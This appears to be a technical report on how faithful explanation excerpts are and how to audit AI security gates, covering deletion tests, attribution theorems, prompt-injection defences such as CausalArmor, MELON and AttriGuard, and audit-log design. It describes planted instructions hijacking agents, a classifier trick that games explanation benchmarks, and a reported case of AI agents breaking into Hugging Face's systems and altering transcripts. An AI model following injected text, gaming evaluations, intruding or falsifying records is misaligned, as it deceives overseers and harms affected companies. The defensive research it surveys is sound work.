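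Carton and colleagues found that human-marked passages were repetitive in film reviews and personal attacks, while in tasks that compare a claim with a text, the parts of a passage tended to depend on each other more. With only six datasets, they couldn't tell how much of this came from the task and how much from the annotators' instructions. Computing the curves also takes many more runs than computing the two basic scores, and it involves removing individual words, which can leave very unnatural text.

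### Scores on unfamiliar data

If missing text disturbs a model, it might do so more when the subject is also new. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT models on one set of reviews and tested them on others. In many cases, the explanations' faithfulness scores were higher on the unfamiliar reviews, though the researchers had expected them to be lower.

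The table shows results for a model trained on Yelp business reviews. DeepLift scores words by comparing the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. The last three columns use comprehensiveness, corrected for the empty input as above.

| Test data | Model's F1 score | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
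| Film-review sentences | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift scores higher on the film reviews because the model is easier to disturb there. Removing random words also has a larger effect, and DeepLift's advantage over random words stays the same. In another test, on grocery reviews, plain attention weights scored 0.22, below the 0.27 for random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging an explanation by how far it exceeds the random score. One method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, beat the random score on every dataset.

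A security team that tracked only the raw scores could draw the wrong conclusion when attackers changed their methods, because the gate would make more mistakes on the unfamiliar inputs while its excerpts appeared more faithful than before.

### Measures that disagree or reward cheating

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Researchers typically use one measure each, and their results are often incompatible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists measures that aren't equivalent, including one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. Methods whose scores add up by design pass this check automatically. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026)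 points out that tests that remove text in proportion to its score remove more information for some methods than for others, which makes the comparison unfair unless the researcher adjusts for it.

A developer can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this by adding a small classifier that recognises whether an input is complete, is only an excerpt, or has had its excerpt removed. Complete inputs go to the original model, so their verdicts and excerpts stay the same. For an excerpt alone, the system reports a probability of 1 for the original verdict, and for an input without its excerpt it reports 0.

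On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of excerpts chosen by attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's F1 score stayed at 92.4. The score for randomly chosen excerpts rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the best score without manipulation, 0.38. Hsia and colleagues also used excerpts that encode the verdict to defeat a measure that relies on a separate evaluator trained on masked texts.

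A vendor could add such a classifier deliberately, or a gate trained to score well on comprehensiveness might learn something similar by itself. The trick works only if test inputs are easy to recognise, so operators are safer designing their own tests with inputs that could pass for ordinary descriptions.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline inputs. A linear method scores each feature by its own effect whenever the model only adds up separate effects. Shapley values, as the SHAP software calculates them, have both properties.

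Someone might want to know whether a small rise in an applicant's income makes a model more likely to approve a loan. The theorem applies to any rule that answers such a question from the scores alone. It compares the rule's worst-case rate of correct answers for models where the answer is yes with its worst-case rate for models where the answer is no. The two rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total achieved by tossing a coin.

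The proof uses the fact that a complete method also depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from this applicant. It starts with a model whose output rises with income near the applicant, then changes the output farther away until the score for income is, say, zero. It does the same with a model whose output falls with income near the applicant. The two models behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have the same score for income, so no rule based on that score can tell them apart.

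The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values, that the baseline includes values some distance away, and that the models are flexible enough to fit the shapes the proof requires, as neural networks usually are. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the scores fail for typical networks. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, SHAP performed about as well as guessing on almost every test.

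The theorem doesn't directly cover sentence deletion, because a sentence has only two values, present or absent, and because leave-one-out isn't complete. But Shapley values can still mislead an operator who wants to know what one deletion would do. Suppose a message contains sentence P, a claim that it comes from the IT department, and sentence Q, a request for the reader's password. The probability of "block" is 0.5 with neither sentence, 0.1 with P alone, 0.5 with Q alone and 0.9 with both. Adding P before Q lowers the probability by 0.4, and adding it after Q raises it by 0.4, so P's Shapley value is zero. Yet deleting P from the full message lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

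Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it. For one numerical feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a small effect with five runs, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. A similar test for ten features that might act together needs about 20,000 runs.

Correlated features are another reason to group related log lines. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scoring them individually can fail even for very simple models, and that scoring them in groups can avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

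### Fairer deletions

Defenders of ablation can answer much of the objection by deleting whole sentences, documents or log events. A five-sentence description with one sentence removed is still grammatical, and someone might well have written it. Language models were also trained on a great deal of incomplete text, so a missing sentence probably disturbs them less than missing pixels disturbed Hooker and colleagues' network. Deleting whole documents or log events is safer still, because their number already varies between inputs.

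The model's prior knowledge remains a problem, as it was for ContextCite. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* found that this knowledge limited the effect of deletion for every method tested. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to identify passages whose content the model already knew. It deletes each passage in turn, adds up the resulting falls in log-probability, and treats any passage that accounts for less than an equal share of the total as already known. But a passage may also fall below that share because the model ignored it.

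Tests can also replace text instead of deleting it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs insert a neutral token to preserve length, but the token may itself be unfamiliar to the model. Carefully chosen natural text is better. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests AI judges by attaching a short label to each of two responses and then swapping the labels, keeping the wording and punctuation the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also uses placebo labels, which look credible but contain no useful information. The operator could change the upload's time from 02:14 to 14:02 to test whether the model treats night and afternoon differently.

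Automatic replacement is less reliable. When Hase and colleagues averaged a model's answers over words that another language model had filled in, accuracy was often more than ten points lower than with the best way of removing words. Fluent replacements can change a text's meaning, and therefore the right answer.

Chrysostomou and Aletras's study uses random deletions of equal length as a control. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* matches its random baseline to the average number of distinct tokens that the explanations remove. If deleting the sentence about build logs also lowered the probability of a block by about 0.5, the drop after deleting the hour would be poor evidence that the hour mattered.

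Operators can also test an explanation method on a cue whose effect they already know. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) sets out the steps for a text classifier. The researcher inserts a marker word into some training examples and labels them according to it, then trains one model with these examples and one without. After checking that the first model uses the marker, the researcher tests whether an explanation method ranks it highest. The check matters because a planted cue may have no effect. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' test, for example, Phi-3-mini didn't need the hidden string to refuse.

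*Would this change your answer?* (2026) does something similar without retraining. It asks a model each question ten times with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and ten times without, and compares how often the model gives the answer the cue suggests. Both versions are natural prompts, so the comparison doesn't depend on damaged text. However, a method that finds one obvious cue may miss several weak signs that add up.

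Deletion directly answers questions about inputs that could easily have occurred. For example, running the gate without a particular email shows whether it would have blocked a command if that email hadn't been in the inbox. Liaw and colleagues define context attribution in these terms, and *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out to detect when untrusted text has overridden a user's request. Deletion also suits a company that is considering removing start times from its descriptions, because the company needs to know about any odd behaviour that results.

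### What would settle the question

Recent studies of current models often rely on deletion without testing whether deletion itself disturbs the model. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a new method won all 40 comparisons in one set of tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The tests replaced sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text. If these tokens disturb the models, that weakens all 40 results as evidence for the method.

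*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) checks directly for damage, though it disables parts of the model instead of deleting text. It counts how often the model then gives an answer that matches neither its memory nor the material it was given. Such answers stayed fairly rare, and where they increased, excluding them didn't change the trend. This check wouldn't work on a decision model, which returns a valid probability however badly an input disturbs it.

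An operator could find out whether deletion is a fair test of a particular gate by using a few hundred real descriptions, each containing a detail with a natural alternative, such as a different hour or an approved destination. The operator would swap in the alternatives and measure how far each swap moves the verdict, including swaps of weak details and of details that matter only together. They would then delete the same details and, as a control, separately delete sentences of equal length that the swaps had shown to be unimportant. If the deletions rank the details in the same order as the swaps, and the control deletions barely move the verdict, the test is fair for that gate. If the control deletions move the verdict about as much as the others, the test mostly measures the disturbance caused by deleting text.

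## Excerpts when an outsider writes part of the input

A deletion test that works on ordinary descriptions can still mislead an operator if someone wrote part of the description to influence the verdict. Researchers tested most explanation methods on film reviews, quiz questions, Wikipedia articles and news stories, whose writers had no stake in how a classifier labeled them. Security systems judge emails, support tickets, web pages and logs, and someone who gains from a wrong verdict may have written some of that text. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who acts only through the text of the email the model judges.

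An outsider who writes part of the input may influence both the verdict and the text that the system quotes for it. A convincing excerpt is then weaker evidence than usual, because the outsider can supply convincing text. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to test what caused an agent's action instead of asking whether the action looks justified. The paper also advises against asking the agent why it acted, since a model that has followed a planted instruction may give a plausible reason for doing so.

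Average scores are also less reassuring when an outsider writes part of the input. If a method misses the real cause of a decision in 5% of film reviews, those failures are accidental, but an outsider has a motive to look for inputs on which the method fails.

### Marking text by origin

A gate can check the influence of outside text only if it can identify which text came from outside. The agent's software has this information when an email or web page arrives, but joining everything into one long prompt discards it. The defence in *CausalArmor* therefore requires the software to keep each tool result separate until the check is done.

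The label should also cover text the agent wrote after reading outside content. When CausalArmor cleans a suspicious passage, it also removes the agent's later reasoning, in case the passage influenced it. Without that step, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time instead of 0.29%.

Some defences, such as Spotlighting, mark outside text in the prompt to help the model distinguish it from instructions. In tests by He and colleagues, Spotlighting made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, planted instructions succeeded 18.3% of the time with Spotlighting and 16.9% with no defence. With Llama 3.3 70B, they succeeded 14.1% of the time with Spotlighting and 15.5% with no defence.

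CaMeL applies the separation much more strictly, by making the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. No attack in the same tests succeeded against it. But with CaMeL, the Gemini agent completed 38% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 58% without a defence, and took 14 times as long.

### Finding planted text

Origin labels narrow the search, but an investigator may still have thousands of outside sentences to examine. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find the harmful one. They planted text in articles to change a model's output, then checked whether ContextCite gave that text the highest score for the output. They wrote some of the planted text by hand and produced the rest with optimisation programs, keeping only the optimised cases that worked.

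| Model and planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimised | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, that planted text ranked first more than 95% of the time, holds only for the Llama cases. The two Phi-3-mini sets are so small that one or two cases can noticeably change the result. In at least one of the misses, the Tupper Lake article, not ranking the planted text first was arguably correct, because the model refused to summarise the article even without that text.

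Every input in the experiment contained planted text. Since ContextCite always ranks some sentence first, the results don't show how often it would make a harmless sentence look suspicious. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose using it to choose sentences for a person to inspect, which is a more modest use than detecting attacks automatically.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, see two weaknesses in using attribution scores to find planted passages. It is hard to choose a cut-off that separates them from clean ones, and the scores are less informative when planted text spoils the model's answer without getting the model to do what the attacker wanted.

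PromptLocate uses a detector trained to recognise pieces of planted instructions. It splits the text where the meaning shifts, finds the segments that contain instructions, and then looks for planted data that follows them. It doesn't need access to the model that gave the verdict, so it can be used when that model is closed. But for the same reason, it can't establish that the text it finds affected the verdict. It is better suited to working out who planted the text, or to recovering a clean input so the operator can repeat the decision.

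### Tracing a bad output through a long input

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds up ablation on long inputs by testing groups of passages first. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25. It scores each group, keeps the best five, splits those in half and repeats with the halves. After six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage. No round compares more than ten groups.

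The scores combine three methods: running the model on a group alone, leave-one-out, and a variant of Shapley values. The variant averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, because a passage that matters only in combination with another contributes little when it is added first.

Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction five times in documents of about 11,000 to 18,000 words and used each method to select five 100-word passages. Across three datasets, 94% to 98% of the passages TracLLM selected contained planted text, compared with 72% to 90% for ContextCite. ContextCite used 500 ablations per output so that the two methods took about the same time. When Llama-3.1-8B cited the passages behind its own output, only 21% to 25% of its citations were correct.

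TracLLM found 77% to 84% of the passages that contained planted text. Finding all of them was nearly impossible, because it could select only five passages and a planted instruction sometimes spanned two.

Testing each passage alone was about as precise as TracLLM and took around five seconds instead of six to eleven minutes. The extra time is worthwhile when passages are harmful only together, like the agent's steps 12, 180 and 190. In a test with two planted passages that each needed the other, TracLLM found 95% of them and testing each passage alone found 14%. (AttnTrace also handles such pairs and is much faster.)

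Removing the passages TracLLM identified provides better evidence that they caused the output. With three planted instructions in each document, the attacks succeeded 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. Removing the five passages it identified cut the rate to 3% or less. In a similar test with false information, the rate of wrong answers on one dataset fell from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% rate without an attack.

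Tracing begins only after a user, a detector or a developer has noticed a bad output. Because of this and its running time, TracLLM is a tool for investigating incidents rather than preventing them.

### Running the decision again

Because a gate has to act before the harm occurs, several defences repeat the agent's decision with part of the input hidden or altered, and compare the two results.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time on the same outside text, but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content. If the agent proposes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the outside text. MELON stores every tool call from the second run and stops the agent if a call in the original run closely resembles a stored one. It has to store the calls because the second run, with no user task to finish first, may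 reach a planted instruction several steps earlier.

AttriGuard leaves the user's request unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite the outside text so that it keeps its facts but no longer reads as an instruction. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." AttriGuard then runs the agent again to check whether it still makes the same call. If the agent uses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

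CausalArmor checks only actions with serious effects, such as sending or writing data. It gives the user's request and each outside passage a leave-one-out score, which is the drop in the action's log-probability when that text is removed, divided by the action's length in tokens. If an outside passage scores higher than the request, a language model cleans that passage and the agent decides again. A smaller model calculates the scores to save time.

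| Defence and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80% → 68% | About twice the model calls |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 60% → 54% | 2.9 times the running time |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 74% → 71% | 1.4 times the running time |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The first two come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, but they use different attacks. The third comes from a simulated shop in which the attacker adapts to the conversation. Results depend heavily on the test. MELON let through 1.3% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B in its own evaluation and 10.5% in the evaluation by He and colleagues. MELON and AttriGuard examine only tool calls, so they don't protect against a misleading written answer.

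### The five-sentence case with one sentence from outside

The same logic applies to a gate's verdict. Suppose sentence D in the description of the upload came from a web page the agent had read, and now says the destination is on the approved list. The record quotes sentence A, which says the user asked the agent to share build logs. The numbers are again invented, and the gate's thresholds are unchanged.

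| Input to the model | Probability of "block" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences | 0.20 | Allow |
| All except A, the quoted sentence | 0.24 | Allow |
| All except D, the outside sentence | 0.88 | Block |

The gate allowed the upload because of a claim on a web page, but an engineer would have little reason to question the excerpt, since A is true, relevant and based on the user's own request. Whichever sentence the record quotes, it should also show that removing the outside text changes the verdict from "allow" to "block".

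If the gate masks everything from outside at once, it needs only one extra run, which at most doubles the compute for each verdict. This also avoids the problem of the repeated warning, because it removes every copy of an outsider's claim. When the verdict changes, the operator can use ContextCite to find which outside sentence was responsible.

The masked run is still a deletion test, so replacing D with a neutral sentence, such as "The destination's approval status is unknown", would be fairer than deleting it.

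### When outside text should change the verdict

A changed verdict doesn't prove that anyone attacked the gate, because outside text sometimes contains the fact that should decide the verdict. If a supplier writes that intruders have taken over its server, the gate should stop uploads to that server rather than ignore the message because it came from outside.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't provide her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool. The tool's answer has to influence the transfer, but the user still chose the recipient.

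To measure the effect on a guardrail, the paper uses 24 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the user had authorised exactly the same action, but one necessary detail came from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. The paper scores each pair with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using two models. With both models, all 24 actions looked more like attacks when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one.

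No threshold fully separated the authorised actions from the unauthorised ones. One strict enough to avoid flagging any authorised action caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other. However, these were constructed cases. A false flag in CausalArmor also doesn't necessarily stop the task, because it leads to cleaning and a second decision, which may be why CausalArmor's agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one.

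Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The defence was therefore useful, even though it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones in a separate test of single decisions. The difference between those two blocking rates could be due to chance.

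The hardest cases come when the user tells the agent to follow outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 ordinary tasks, and all nine involved such instructions. Zhu and colleagues regard these tasks as real security risks, while AttriGuard's evaluation (He et al.) excludes tasks of this kind. Both positions are reasonable, but an operator whose users often delegate work this way is likely to see a higher rate of interruptions than the published figures.

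An email filter can mask one part of a message at a time and see which way the verdict changes. Masking all outside text would leave nothing to judge, because the outsider wrote the whole message. If the verdict becomes "malicious" only when a particular sentence is masked, that sentence was making the rest of the email look safe, and someone should check it. A sentence that makes the email look worse is less of a concern, unless the sender would gain from a false alarm.

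When a verdict changes, the gate's best response is to check the outsider's claim against a source the outsider can't edit. In the worked case, the gate could look up the destination in the company's own approved list. If the list confirms the web page's claim, the upload no longer depends on the outsider, but the password file is still a separate reason to stop it.

### Relying on more than one method

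Outside text can make explanation methods give misleading results, and a fixed set of test attacks can make any defence look stronger than it is. An operator therefore shouldn't allow a dangerous action based on only one method's explanation. A second method helps most if it fails for different reasons. ContextCite and leave-one-out both delete text and can miss a claim that appears many times, so their agreement gives less assurance than agreement between either one and a run with all outside text masked.

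*CausalArmor* recommends against using its defence alone and suggests combining it with narrow tool permissions for the agent and user confirmation of risky actions. These controls don't depend on explaining the model correctly. A fixed rule against sending password files outside the company would have stopped the upload, regardless of the web page's claims about the destination.

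## What a stored record of excerpts can support in oversight

When a gate allows or blocks a command, the audit trail records the verdict and the excerpt cited for it. Months later, an engineer may consult that entry to check whether a block was right, or an investigator may consult it to learn how a password file left the company. How useful the excerpt is to them depends on whether it is authentic (really in the input), relevant, justifying (enough to support the verdict under the company's policy) or causal.

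### Five uses of an audit trail

Confirming a single verdict is the least demanding use of the record, because the engineer doesn't need to know what caused the verdict. For the blocked upload, the engineer only needs to check the quoted sentences against the input and the company's rules, including any exceptions. An excerpt can rarely confirm an "allow" verdict this way.

An investigator reconstructing an incident needs to know its cause. The gate allowed the upload because of a web page's claim about the destination, but the record quoted the user's request to share build logs. That quotation is authentic and relevant, but it would mislead the investigator about the cause. The record does help establish what a reviewer saw at the time and whether they had reason to object.

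In an appeal, it is easy to confuse whether an excerpt justifies a decision with whether it caused the decision. Suppose a company automatically suspends an employee's account after the gate blocks several uploads, and tells the employee that the reason was a password file. If the employee shows that the file contained only dummy passwords for testing, the suspension should probably end, because its stated justification no longer holds. But if the gate blocked the uploads because they happened at night, the employee has argued against the wrong reason, and the next night-time upload may lead to another suspension. An excerpt used in an appeal therefore has to identify the cause of the decision as well as justify it, or the company has to say plainly that the excerpt doesn't describe the cause.

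Excerpts can also mislead people who look for patterns in the gate's decisions. Suppose a second model chose the excerpts for 10,000 blocks, and a security team finds that 6,000 of the excerpts mention passwords. That count mostly reflects how the second model selects excerpts. The team could learn more by instead comparing how often the gate blocks outside uploads at each hour of the day. A higher rate at night wouldn't prove that the hour itself affects the gate's decisions, because night-time uploads might be more dangerous. To test for that effect, the team could take a few hundred stored descriptions of daytime uploads, change only the hour, and run the gate again.

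The hardest use of a stored record is detecting that a model relies on something it shouldn't. A method that selects convincing reasons will tend to leave out an improper one, which may not be a passage at all. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) describes an audit in which language models rated the same sentences as less professional and more toxic when they were in African American English instead of Standard American English. A filter with this fault could quote an authentic, relevant passage every time it blocked a message. Deleting one sentence at a time might not expose the fault either, because the remaining sentences would be in the same dialect. Someone has to suspect that dialect affects the decisions and test whole messages rewritten in another dialect.

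| Use | What the excerpt must be | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a single verdict | Authentic, relevant and justifying | Match the words to the stored input, then have someone who knows the task apply the policy and its exceptions |
| Reconstruct an incident | Authentic and causal | Match the words, then run ablations on the original model version, including a run with outside text masked |
| Answer an appeal | Authentic, relevant, justifying and causal | Apply the policy to decide whether the verdict stands, and use ablation or replacement to check the stated reason |
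| Find patterns across thousands of verdicts | Causal | Run the same ablations on a random sample |
| Detect improper reliance | Causal, though the cause may not be a passage | Change the suspected detail in many stored inputs and compare the verdicts |

Every test in the table needs the original input, and all but the policy check and the matching of words also need the model.

### A record that someone can test later

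A log can record every decision but omit the details needed to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. An entry that reads "upload blocked, 0.92, password file" has the same fault.

A testable entry for the blocked upload could look like this:

| What to store | Entry | What it makes possible |
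|---|---|---|
| Full input, exactly as the model received it | All five sentences, in order, with any policy text | Checking the quotation, and deleting or changing text |
| Origin of each part | User, agent, company software or outside source | Masking everything an outsider wrote |
| Model and settings | Exact version, wording of the question, thresholds of 0.30 and 0.80 | Repeating the verdict |
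| Output | 0.92 for "block"; command blocked | Measuring how far a change moves the verdict |
| Excerpt and its method | Sentence C, chosen by a second model after the verdict | Knowing what the excerpt is evidence of |
| Ablation results, if any | 0.90 without C, 0.40 without E | Finding the cause even after the input has gone |
| Human decision | Engineer upheld the block after reading C | Separating the gate's mistakes from the reviewer's |

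The entry has to state how the sentence was chosen, because that determines what the sentence is evidence of. If a select-then-predict model had chosen C, the predictor couldn't have used the hour, but a second model's choice of C doesn't rule that out.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of agents log the influence of retrieved information on decisions, along with inputs, tool calls and outputs. A program can't log influence as directly as it logs an input, but it can store each sentence's source and the verdict reached without the outside sentences. A reader can work out the influence from these.

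Keeping the model available is harder than keeping the text. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes outside investigators from METR, who could not query the main model involved and found that the agents had altered some transcripts. An operator that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy of each version it uses. One that rents a model should assume that the vendor will eventually retire it, and should run any ablations it expects to need before then. Either way, a later test should begin by repeating the original call. If the stored input now gives 0.75 instead of 0.92, ablations run now may not explain the old verdict.

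An audit trail also needs protection against later changes. A common technique is to store in each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records of this general kind, with related entries linked so an auditor can tell which ones are missing.

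A hash can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most respondents who had noticed a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories, or falsified entries. Software should therefore record the input, output and excerpt at the moment of the verdict, before anyone knows whether the case will cause trouble.

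### Keeping the input, and for how long

If the company keeps the excerpt but not the input, nobody can confirm that the quotation is accurate, see what it leaves out, or measure comprehensiveness. An investigator with the stored probability and the original model could still measure the sufficiency gap, but even a small gap wouldn't show whether the hour had also influenced the verdict.

Privacy is a much better reason than storage space for keeping less of the inputs. They can contain private emails, customers' details, and passwords that an agent has read, so the archive would be valuable to a thief. EU data protection law also requires companies to limit how much personal data they hold and for how long. Storage space is a minor obstacle. A 2,000-token input takes up roughly 8 kilobytes, so a company that checks a million commands a day would need about 1.5 terabytes for six months of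 inputs.

If a company removes sensitive text after the verdict, the stored input no longer matches the one the verdict was based on. Replacing passwords and account numbers with placeholders before the gate's model processes them is better, because the company can then store the model's exact input without storing the secrets. The verdict may depend on whether a file contains passwords, but it rarely depends on what the passwords are. This works less well for personal emails, where the verdict may depend on the sensitive text itself.

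Some companies may prefer to delete the input and keep only a hash of it. If another copy turns up later, perhaps in the sender's mailbox, the hash can confirm that it matches. But nobody can recover the text from the hash to run a model on it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs for as long as incidents and appeals usually take to appear, with tight restrictions on who can read them. Before deleting an input, the company can run a standard set of ablations and save the results, but it can't run new ones on that input afterward. Deleting the inputs of allowed commands first would be a mistake, even though they are the most numerous and seem the least interesting, because any missed attack will be among them.

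### Whether existing records are good enough

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) examines whether organisations could reconstruct automated decisions from the evidence their systems produce. It considers six kinds of evidence: the context of the decision, its logic, the boundaries and thresholds that applied, indicators of its quality, any override or escalation, and the timing and order of events. Solozobov then rates four types of system by how many of the six they produce without extra instrumentation.

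| Type of system | Share produced automatically | Share with half credit for partial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning with human oversight | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents that delegate to each other | 0.00 | 0.17 |

These scores are one researcher's judgments about kinds of system, not measurements of real archives. The order is the same in both columns, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the scoring. Machine learning with human oversight looks very poor under one scoring, at 0.17, and tolerable under the other, at 0.58, because an operator who adds the right logging can obtain most of its evidence.

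A gate like Microsoft's, where code applies thresholds and fixed rules to a model's probabilities, belongs in the second row. The agent whose commands it checks may belong in the last row. A company could therefore have a good record of why its gate blocked the upload but almost no record of why the agent attempted it.

Solozobov also separates replaying a decision from judging it. In one example, a fraud model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75, and the payment goes through. Replaying the decision would produce 0.72 again, but it wouldn't show whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for this type of payment or whether the model had the right data. In another example, out-of-date information lowers a payment's score from 0.85 to 0.62. The record accurately shows what the model received, so it looks like the record of a correctly scored, low-risk payment.

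Ablation also can't reveal that a recent transaction was missing, because it only tests which parts of the stored input mattered. A payment that the model wrongly flags usually leads to a review and a case file, but a fraud that it misses leaves no further trace until someone complains. To find such cases, an operator has to compare stored inputs with the original data sources.

Better records let auditors answer some questions that ordinary logs can't. *Brain API* (2026) tests a system that decides which software capability should handle a request. From the system's decision records, an auditor could answer all six test questions, such as which alternatives were available, compared with two from an ordinary log of admissions and refusals. An auditor could also reproduce all ten test decisions from the records alone. But the paper tests its own system on its own questions, and reproducing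 a decision only confirms that the system chose the highest-ranked option its policy permitted, without checking the ranking itself. For the blocked upload, the equivalent check would confirm that 0.92 is above 0.80.

There is little public evidence on whether companies can rely on the excerpts in their records. Gabani surveyed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. None of the 18 fraud sources reported calibration, time per decision or cost per decision. One of the most thorough evaluated 500 credit-card investigations for the evidence they recovered and the consistency of their logic, but didn't test the system against an adversary. Gabani found that the integrity of explanations was among the areas with the weakest evidence, and found no study of how appeals against such decisions work in practice.

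Gabani did the survey alone, and organisations that fight fraud have good reasons not to publish details. A later check also found newer work that does report calibration. So the survey shows only that outsiders can't see this evidence, not that companies lack it. A company buying such a system should ask for the evidence or test the excerpts on its own cases.

### Choosing verdicts to audit

At some gates, operators could run ablations on every verdict, but many will prefer to test a sample. They should test a random sample and every disputed case, and record the two sets of results separately. Each disputed case needs its own answer, but disputed cases can't show how often excerpts are wrong, because people dispute only the decisions they notice and dislike. For example, disputes will include blocked uploads that employees complain about but miss the uploads that attackers got through.

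The size of the random sample depends on how rare a fault the operator wants to find. If a fault affects a share p of verdicts, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of verdicts, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected verdict. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, and the operator would need to sample about 3,000 verdicts to reach 95%. The ablations must also be able to detect the fault in an affected verdict.

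The operator should sample blocked and allowed commands separately. If a gate checks a million commands a day and blocks 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 commands would contain about five blocks. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) suggests that systems that can't store every record in full should always log each halt and each change between running and halting, and sample the rest. This saves space, but it records blocks more completely than allowed commands, and a gate's most dangerous mistakes are usually commands it allowed. For allowed commands, rerunning the check with all outside text masked is often more useful than searching for the most influential sentence.

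The main figure to report is the share of filed excerpts that pass a stated test. One possible test is whether removing the excerpt lowers the verdict's probability clearly more than removing random text of the same length. If the excerpts for 280 of 400 sampled blocks pass, the operator can estimate that about 70% of its excerpts on blocks have a real effect, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. It can then check which parts of the input influenced the other 120 verdicts. If the start time is often among them but almost never appears in the excerpts, the operator has found the fault in the worked case without waiting for a complaint.

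### What the law requires

Most of the decisions discussed so far fall outside the laws that require explanations. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It doesn't mention excerpts, and for most systems it doesn't require the log to contain the full input. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

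Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An excerpt could help them interpret the output, but a convincing excerpt that didn't cause the verdict could make over-reliance worse.

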